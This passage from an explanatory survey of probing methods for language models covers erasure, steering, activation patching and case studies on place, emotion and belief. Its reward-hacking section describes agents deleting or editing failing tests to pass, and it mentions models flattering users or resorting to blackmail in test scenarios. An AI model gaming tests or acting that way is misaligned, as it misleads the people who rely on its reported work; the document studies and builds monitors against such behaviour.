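| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
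| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far better than guessing, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing the coarse part-of-speech tags lowered performance by 32 points, and random removal explains only about four of those. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. This is weak evidence of no relation, because only a very strong correlation would have been significant with six data points. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a readable property can be unused. The first row shows very little, because BERT has only 768 numbers per token and removing almost any 738 directions would ruin it.

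The result for phrase boundaries applies to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from the context, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for erasing random directions.

### Removing too little or too much

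*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets two requirements for a test of this kind. The intervention should be complete, meaning that it fully removes or changes the concept, and selective, meaning that it leaves other properties unchanged. (This is unrelated to selectivity on a control task.) The researchers measure both with further probes, which check what the activations encode after the intervention.

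Unchanged behaviour after erasure does not prove that the network ignores the concept, because the erasure may be incomplete. Iterative nullspace projection removes only what linear probes can find, so a nonlinear copy may survive. The network may also hold the information elsewhere, for instance at another token. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components, which do nothing on a task until something upstream fails.

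Erasing too much can make an unused concept look used. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for a perfect probe. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is positive if a sentence contains a negation, and the second is positive if the sentence contradicts the one before it. A classifier detects contradictions from the second activation alone. Four sentences have these activations:

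| Activations | Negation? | Contradiction? | Activations after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | yes | no | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | no | no | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | no | yes | (−2, 2) |

The first activation identifies negation perfectly, but two of the sentences lie only 1 unit from the boundary. With the direction (1,1), all four lie about 1.41 units from the boundary, so a probe fitted to maximize the gap will use (1,1). Removing that direction produces the last column. The contradiction classifier never used negation, yet it can no longer classify two of the four sentences. Its input is now half the original second activation minus half the original first, so the erasure has made it depend on negation.

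Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained language models. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so that the classifiers did not use it, and then erased the concept. On a dataset of contradictions, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%. In each case, amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that the classifier used the concept. Balancing the data so that concept and task are uncorrelated helps, but on a synthetic dataset, enough rounds of erasure still destroyed the classifier.

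Random directions do not detect this error, because they are not aimed at the features the task needs. A second control, used by Elazar and colleagues, can sometimes detect it. After the erasure, they gave BERT the correct label of the erased property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. A failure to recover means the erasure removed more than the property. Recovery is harder to interpret when the concept and task are strongly correlated, because a negation label that agrees with the contradiction label 90% of the time could restore 90% accuracy by itself. As a direct check, Kumar and colleagues recommend running the same erasure on a classifier known not to use the concept and confirming that nothing happens.

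Random directions are also a weak control because the activation vector has only a small component along most of them, so removing one hardly changes the vector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, therefore also tested random directions that removed as much of the vector as the real one. They studied models trained on both text and images, and removed the direction that separates the two while the models solved text-only problems. At one layer of Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points but raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6. Including a comparison task helps to distinguish the loss of a concept from general damage. In a test over the first eight layers, removing the real direction lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 15.2 points more than on the Boolean one.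 Removing the matched random directions lowered it slightly less on the navigation task than on the Boolean one.

Zhang and colleagues also found a readable direction that failed the test. BAGEL, which can both interpret and generate images, has a separate route for each. A probe using only the text–image direction from the interpreting route was 73% accurate, but removing this direction hurt performance on spatial tasks no more than on the other tasks.

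### Taking a truth direction apart

Parts of a probe's direction may not affect behaviour, even when the direction as a whole does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this using the truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, the direction still separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

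To divide the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This one had 16,384 features. Feature *i* has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ and, for each input, a strength *f*ᵢ, which is usually zero. The researchers ranked the features in two ways:

- by |*w* · *d*ᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe's direction *w*;
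- by the average size of ∂*M*/∂*f*ᵢ, where *M* is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", which measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature.

The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would give about 0.6. The researchers then removed a set of features *F* by subtracting their contributions:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, summed over the features in *F*

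Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output did not cause the flips. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did.

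These figures somewhat overstate the gap. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only features 8.5%. The random features are a weak control because most of them are inactive on any given statement, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. The researchers had also chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

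That last choice does not explain everything, because the features with the highest sensitivity alone flipped only 5.4%. High sensitivity therefore did not guarantee a large effect when the feature was removed, which is also a reason for caution about TCAV. The most effective 16 features flipped 17.6%, and the method that selected them used only the probe's weights and how active the features were. A probe's weights can thus help to find the features that matter, but a large weight means little if the feature is seldom active.

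Removing the entire truth direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction did have an effect, though the title could suggest otherwise. The ablation did not make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so it had few "False" answers to change. These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, and that model was not good at following the instruction to lie.

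### Steering

Steering adds a concept direction to the activations and measures whether the output shows more of the concept:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Erasure tests whether a behaviour depends on the concept's representation, while steering tests whether strengthening the representation is enough to produce the behaviour. For example, Barez and colleagues report that adding or removing the difference in mean activations between requests a model refuses and requests it complies with can strongly change how often it refuses.

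A strong enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so the size of the push matters. If *v* is the average activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, α = 1 moves a typical negative example to where a typical positive one lies. At α = 10, the activations may be far from any the model produces by itself, and its response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers should report results at several strengths, check that the text is still coherent, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

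Steering can also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism other than the one being tested. A vector added late in the network may only make certain words more likely, as the toxicity direction in GPT-2-medium probably did with obscenities.

Failed steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, but the model may rely on differences between tokens. Zhang and colleagues could not reliably improve Chameleon's navigation by adding a direction, even though removing it had been very damaging. They conclude that the model uses the direction's strength at each token, which adding a constant vector cannot reproduce.

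### Swapping activations between inputs

In activation patching, researchers run the network on a source input and save some of its activations. They then run it on a target input, replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and let the network finish. If the answer moves towards the source's answer, the replaced activations affect it. To swap only what lies along a direction *v* of length 1, they use

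*h*′ = *h*(target) + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(target)) *v*

This sets the target's probe score to the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. Unlike in steering, a real input produced the new score.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares patching with probing in a 12-layer transformer that had learned to count black squares and rectangles in simple images. The transformer answered correctly on all training and test images. It divides each image into patches, with one token per patch, and reads its answer from an extra token called CLS.

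The researchers took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. In early layers, moving B's activations into the copy changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, they moved A's activations instead, although A is in both images. This should have made no difference if A's token described only A, but the answer again changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. They found the same patterns in 20 pairs of images.

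| Tokens and layers | Can a linear probe read the total count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, early | poorly | yes, when it adds or removes an object |
| Objects, middle | poorly, but increasingly well | yes, even for an object in both images |
| Objects, final | yes, over 90% | no |
| CLS, middle | yes, about 90% | no |
| CLS, final | yes, over 90% | yes |

The model does not use the information in the final object tokens, because these tokens cannot affect the answer once attention has moved information into the CLS token for the last time. Later layers do, however, build on the CLS token from the middle layers. The researchers suggest that attention is still adding information to it at that point, so later additions override the swapped value, but they call this explanation preliminary.

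The poor readings from the middle object tokens may be partly due to the probes, which were linear and trained on only about 750 images. But swaps in larger images also suggest that these tokens hold something less than the total. In one test, the source image had three objects and the target image had only one of them, a rectangle. Moving the rectangle's activations from the source to the target raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Patching alone would have shown that the tokens mattered, but not that they carried such an imprecise count.

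### The dispute over patching illusions

Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping activations along a single direction can change the output even if the network does not normally use that direction. The effect requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but lies in the null space of everything downstream. It also requires a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value for all normal inputs. Swapping along the sum of the two transfers some of the difference in the disconnected direction to the dormant one.

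Their smallest example takes a number *x*, computes the hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which is *x* again. Only *h*₃ carries the signal to the output, because *h*₁ is disconnected and *h*₂ is dormant. With a source of 5 and a target of 1, swapping along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ changes the target's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though *h*₃ hasn't changed.

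They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, the model fills in "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to attention heads that signal which position holds the repeated name, and found no significant contribution from the MLP at layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream, then swapped activations along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The middle column below gives the fall in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference remains.

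| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect on the preference, although swapping the whole layer had none. Removing the direction's null-space part, which cannot influence the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real representation of name position. They propose this comparison as a general test for illusions.

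Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects are facts about how networks distribute information. They say normal activations usually vary partly within the null space of later weights, so a good direction may lie partly there too. In the three-activation network, even *h*₃ seems to fail the proposed test, because without its null-space part, the swap from 5 to 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

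But the swapping formula requires a direction of length 1, and that calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and *h*₃ passes. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden activations exchanges the roles of the two directions, and say that the distinction is artificial in such a small example.

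Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that the other measure can be high when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that removes half of the preference is important. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues rightly call overfitting.

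When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, swapping along their direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of the answers, while swapping along their direction in the MLP changed about 4%. Neither group thinks that this MLP carries the position of the name, but they disagree about whether a successful swap along a partly disconnected direction would show something real about the network.

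Ordinary concept probes are not trained to change the output, so they are less likely than distributed alignment search to find a dormant direction. They can still find one by accident, especially in the hidden activations of an MLP, where the null space is large. A researcher who swaps along a probe's direction there should also swap the whole layer, and repeat the test with the null-space part of the direction removed. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

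### What a passed test establishes

If removing a direction damages the behaviour that needs the concept but leaves other behaviour intact, the damaged behaviour depends on that direction for the inputs tested. If replacing an input's value along the direction with the value from a source input changes the model's answer to the source input's answer, changing the representation is enough to change the behaviour. Together with evidence that the direction represents the intended concept, these results justify saying that the model uses the concept at that point in the network.

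These interventions do not show how the network computed the concept. In the counting transformer, swapping the final CLS token changes the answer from 1 to 2, and it would do so whether the earlier layers had added up the objects one by one or compared the image with stored patterns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their ablations show that text-only navigation depends on the direction, but not which circuits write to it or read from it.

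## What probes have found for place, emotion, belief and cheating

Few studies run all the checks described so far on a single concept. Researchers have used probes to read place and time, emotion, other people's beliefs, and cheating from language models, and the evidence for each has different gaps.

### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They paired the names of about 40,000 places with their latitude and longitude, and made separate sets for the United States and New York City. They also paired historical figures with their year of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. Their main probe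 was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for. For a given name, the placement error is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

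| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Placement error | Placement error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

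The last column concerns an alternative explanation. Suppose the model has one direction per country, active only for places in that country. A probe could then predict latitude by giving the French direction a weight of 46, the Kenyan one a weight of 0, and so on:

predicted latitude = Σ (latitude of country *c*) × (1 if the place is in *c*, otherwise 0)

If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe would put every French town in the middle of France. The geography would be in the probe's weights, which it learned from the labels.

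Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data, or one state, borough, century, decade or year for the other datasets. The error for the world map more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. Predictions for the missing country tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the data but in the wrong place. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location, because directions for regions that cross borders could produce the same result. In New York, predictions for a missing borough were not much better than guessing.

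They did not train probes on a randomised network. The test on Pythia-160m showed that word vectors alone can account for much of the variation in coordinates, so part of the 0.911 may come from the names themselves.

For a causal test, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this neuron at various values on prompts such as "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" changed the predicted decade for all three works tested, a song, a film and a book. Setting a space neuron to zero hurt the model's predictions most on text such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word is "Europe". These tests show that some neurons aligned with the probe affect relevant predictions, but the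 release-date test covered only three titles, and neither test removed the probe's whole direction.

Researchers dispute whether language models learn only a huge collection of correlations or a coherent model of the world that the text describes. Gurnee and Tegmark take their results as evidence for the second view, but they claim to have found only "basic ingredients" of a world model. They conjecture, but do not show, that the language model uses these ingredients for wider inference.

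A sceptic can reply that text itself contains rough information about where places are, because the names of neighbouring towns tend to occur together. Earlier researchers had recovered approximate coordinates from such statistics, although only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. Finding coordinates in a model with a probe is therefore compatible with both views. Better evidence would be a model that uses its coordinates to work out something it has not read, such as which of two obscure villages is further north, and gives a different answer when researchers change the coordinates.

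Later work suggests that the representation is more complicated than a straight timeline. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses two of the datasets with Llama 2-7b. An ordinary probe predicts the year, whereas this paper's method looks for several smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can read. Together, these functions describe a curve through activation space. Gurnee and Tegmark's direction may capture only part of that curve.

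### Emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character experiencing that emotion. They labelled each story with the emotion word from its instruction, and checked the labels by reading ten stories for each of 30 emotions.

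For each story, the researchers averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties, they also found the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral conversations, and removed these directions from every vector.

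The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. The researchers wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning, and the vector for the implied emotion generally responded. They also used templates in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, which a count of emotional words could not explain.

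To test whether the model uses these representations, Sofroniew and colleagues repeatedly asked it to choose between two activities from a set of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the reading for "blissful" and at −0.74 with the reading for "hostile". With 64 activities, even the largest of 171 chance correlations would seldom exceed 0.45. But the correlation alone could simply mean that the model prefers pleasant activities and the "blissful" vector detects them.

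They then added emotion vectors to the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An activity that gains 212 points on the usual Elo scale wins about 77% of comparisons with an activity that previously had the same score. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly that vector's reading had originally correlated with preference.

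Each added vector was half as long as a typical residual-stream vector. A change that large could disrupt the model generally, but general disruption would not explain why equally large vectors moved preferences in opposite directions. The vectors also can't have worked just by making emotional words more likely, because the model only had to answer "A" or "B". They may have changed how the model interpreted the description of an activity. The researchers also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail in test scenarios.

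Representing an emotion is different from feeling it. The "afraid" vector can be active because a user describes a break-in or because a character in a story is frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of any character's emotional state, including that of the assistant character. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that depends on these representations and resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion, and they say this does not imply subjective experience. Probing and steering cannot settle whether a model feels fear, because they could give the same results either way.

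The experiments also don't show how the model forms a representation of "desperate" from text about an eviction notice, or which components turn that representation into a preference.

### Other people's beliefs

To tell whether a model represents someone's belief, researchers need stories in which the belief is false, because otherwise a probe for the belief could just be detecting the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and labeled whether Noor would consider it true and whether an all-knowing observer would, so the two labels differ when Noor misses the swap.

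They trained a separate logistic regression on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using its activations at the last token. Many heads predicted the facts accurately. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on validation data. The best scores are probably somewhat too high because they were the highest among 1,024 heads. The good heads were clustered, though, and heads that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others.

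Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads while the model answered two-option questions. They used a probe trained on both labels together and pushed towards "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Steering | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
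|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "believed but false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering clearly changed the models' answers, while random directions hardly did. Whether it made the models better at tracking beliefs, as the researchers suggest, is less clear. In every false-belief question, the correct option is something the character believes although it is false, so the steering favours the right answer whatever the story says. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and the share of stories for which it answered both questions correctly was no higher than with a random direction. Mistral improved much more on this measure, but it started with a strong bias towards the actual facts, and offsetting that bias can raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

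The same direction also had some effect on other tasks. When Mistral had to predict what a character with a false belief would do, the direction raised its accuracy from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction. This is evidence that the direction works for more than one form of question.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of the all-knowing perspective are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the rewording should not matter. A probe for such beliefs therefore needs tests on reworded stories.

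Zhu and colleagues calculated which words in a story most affect the probe's readings. These included the words for what the character wants, the event that changes the situation, and whether the character notices it. This identifies the relevant inputs to the computation but not how the model combines them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism, in which the model looks back to information held at earlier tokens.

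### Cheating on a task

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent (a model that works through a programming task in steps) might delete a test that its program fails. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. These rates depend on a broad definition, since Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as well as tampering.

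Goodfire computed a difference-of-means direction for cheating from simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, and another was about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. These texts share little vocabulary with the training examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like cheating in general. But it may also activate when a model reads about cheating, so a useful monitor has to distinguish reading about cheating from doing it. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a second language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

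Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures for a different set of probes in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. A stronger model labelled most of the attempts using the code, the tests and the results of running them, and a rule labelled the rest negative. In an audit of 305 attempts, the labels agreed with the judgement of humans assisted by a language model 97% of the time.

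The label marks an attempted shortcut, whether or not it worked. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, a label based on success would count the attempt as honest, although the behaviour is the same as in a successful shortcut. When the researchers reviewed attempts that an initial screen had skipped, they found 8,413 more positives, mostly failed shortcuts that a success-based label would miss.

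A model may cheat more often on hard problems, so a probe could score well by recognising hard problems instead of cheating. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, calculated the AUC for each problem, and averaged the results. The average was 0.997 on problems that were not in the monitor's training data. This monitor combines probes with simple features of the finished code and tests, so the result can't be attributed to the activations alone. The combined monitor added about 8 milliseconds, and a version that uses only activations can flag cheating before the agent has finished writing.

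Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so the researchers got more examples by using prompts that permitted shortcuts. One told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The researchers compared attempts made under the same kind of prompt, and the probes also had AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on separate data without the permission. This makes it less likely that the probes had only learned to detect the permission.

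The labels are weaker in an earlier study. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart. These classifiers may detect the additional training instead of the hacking, much as a probe for a secret word can identify the copy of the model that has the word. The monitor built from them still transferred to models trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

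Some cheating is visible without a probe. In Jiang and colleagues' runs with editable tests, 98.2% of the cheating attempts changed the tests. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post, argues that a probe adds little when checking the output can already reveal the hack. Probes are more useful when no such check exists, or when cheating has to be detected before the output is complete.

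A detector only has to flag cheating correctly, so none of these results required an account of how the model decides to cheat, or evidence that it uses the direction the probe reads. Jiang and colleagues even used a probe's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, and the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. But researchers who don't know the mechanism have to test the probe again whenever the model or its tasks change.

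### Probes in deployed systems

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed that deployment, compared one selected probe with a simple linear probe that averages over tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt. They set the probes' thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare.

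| Test set | Selected probe | Averaged linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, legitimate security requests | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, legitimate security conversations | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
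| Missed attacks, long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |

The averaged probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. The selected probe, which uses the highest average over short windows, catches most of these but still misses a quarter of attacks that develop over a conversation. The researchers got a lower overall error when they used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, though the uncertainty was large. These figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

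Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. They divided conversations into chunks and had a language model label each one, so if a user asks for a computer worm and the model refuses, the request counts as harmful but the reply does not. The probe has about 350,000 weights and updates its score at every token, taking earlier tokens into account. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult but harmless validation conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%.

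A 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when misuse is rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 93% of them and flags 5% of the rest raises 93 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The false-alarm rate should be lower on everyday traffic than on deliberately difficult examples, but operators have to measure it on everyday traffic to confirm this.

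A threshold may also produce more false alarms than intended. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets thresholds for monitors of language-model agents so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate stays within a chosen limit. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a 5% limit produced no false alarms in the test data, but a 10% limit produced a false-alarm rate of 18.7%. The guarantee holds only if the test runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which may not have been true here. In another setting, the method set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless examples. Even if none had triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 12%.

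### The four concepts compared

| Concept | Decodable? | Used by the model? | Computation known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Yes, for well-known places and dates; poorly within New York City | Partly: changing one related neuron changes predicted dates | No |
| Emotion | Yes, including emotions that the text only implies | Yes, for choices between activities | No |
| Other people's beliefs | Yes, from some attention heads | Steering changes answers, but does not clearly improve belief tracking | Not for these directions; a 2025 paper proposes a mechanism for belief tracking |
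| Cheating on a task | Yes, most accurately in combination with features of the code | Not established | No |

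## Why reading a concept does not reveal how it is computed

Probes can read place, emotion, other people's beliefs and cheating from language models, but they don't reveal how the model arrives at these concepts. More accurate probes wouldn't either, because a probe is a function of the activations at one point in a network, and different computations can produce the same activations there. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which image networks tended to recognise elephants by their hide rather than their shape. A probe for "elephant" late in a network could be perfectly accurate whether the network relied on hide or shape.

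### Three senses of granularity

An explanation can be coarse or fine in several ways, so it is imprecise to say that probes are too coarse to explain a computation.

Researchers can study large or small parts of a network, such as a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. Zhu and colleagues' belief probes each read one attention head, which is a smaller part than the entire residual stream.

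Concepts can also be coarse or fine. "True" covers many cases, including true negated statements and true statements about cities, and a researcher can train a separate probe for each. The 171 emotions in Sofroniew and colleagues' study are finer concepts than "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

Finally, a probe describes the network's state at one layer, not the process that produced it. Probing each layer in turn may show that a concept becomes readable between layers 10 and 15, but it doesn't show what those layers did to make it readable.

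Making an explanation finer in one of these ways does not make it finer in the others. A probe that reads a very narrow concept from a single neuron still shows only what the network represents at one point in its computation. The explanation "the early layers detect which name is repeated, and the later layers use this to output the other name" describes a process, even though its parts are whole groups of layers. Probes mainly lack detail about the steps of the computation.

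### Two networks with the same output

A small example shows why the steps are missing. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are 1 when on and 0 when off, and has to detect whether exactly one of them is on. Two networks can do this with two hidden units each:

- Network A: *h*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*), *z* = *h*₁ + *h*₂
- Network B: *h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*), *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), *z* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

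Network A checks whether *a* is on without *b*, checks whether *b* is on without *a*, and adds the results. Network B counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if the count is 2. The last row of the table shows an input that neither network was designed for.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | A: hidden units | A: *z* | B: hidden units | B: *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
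| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 |

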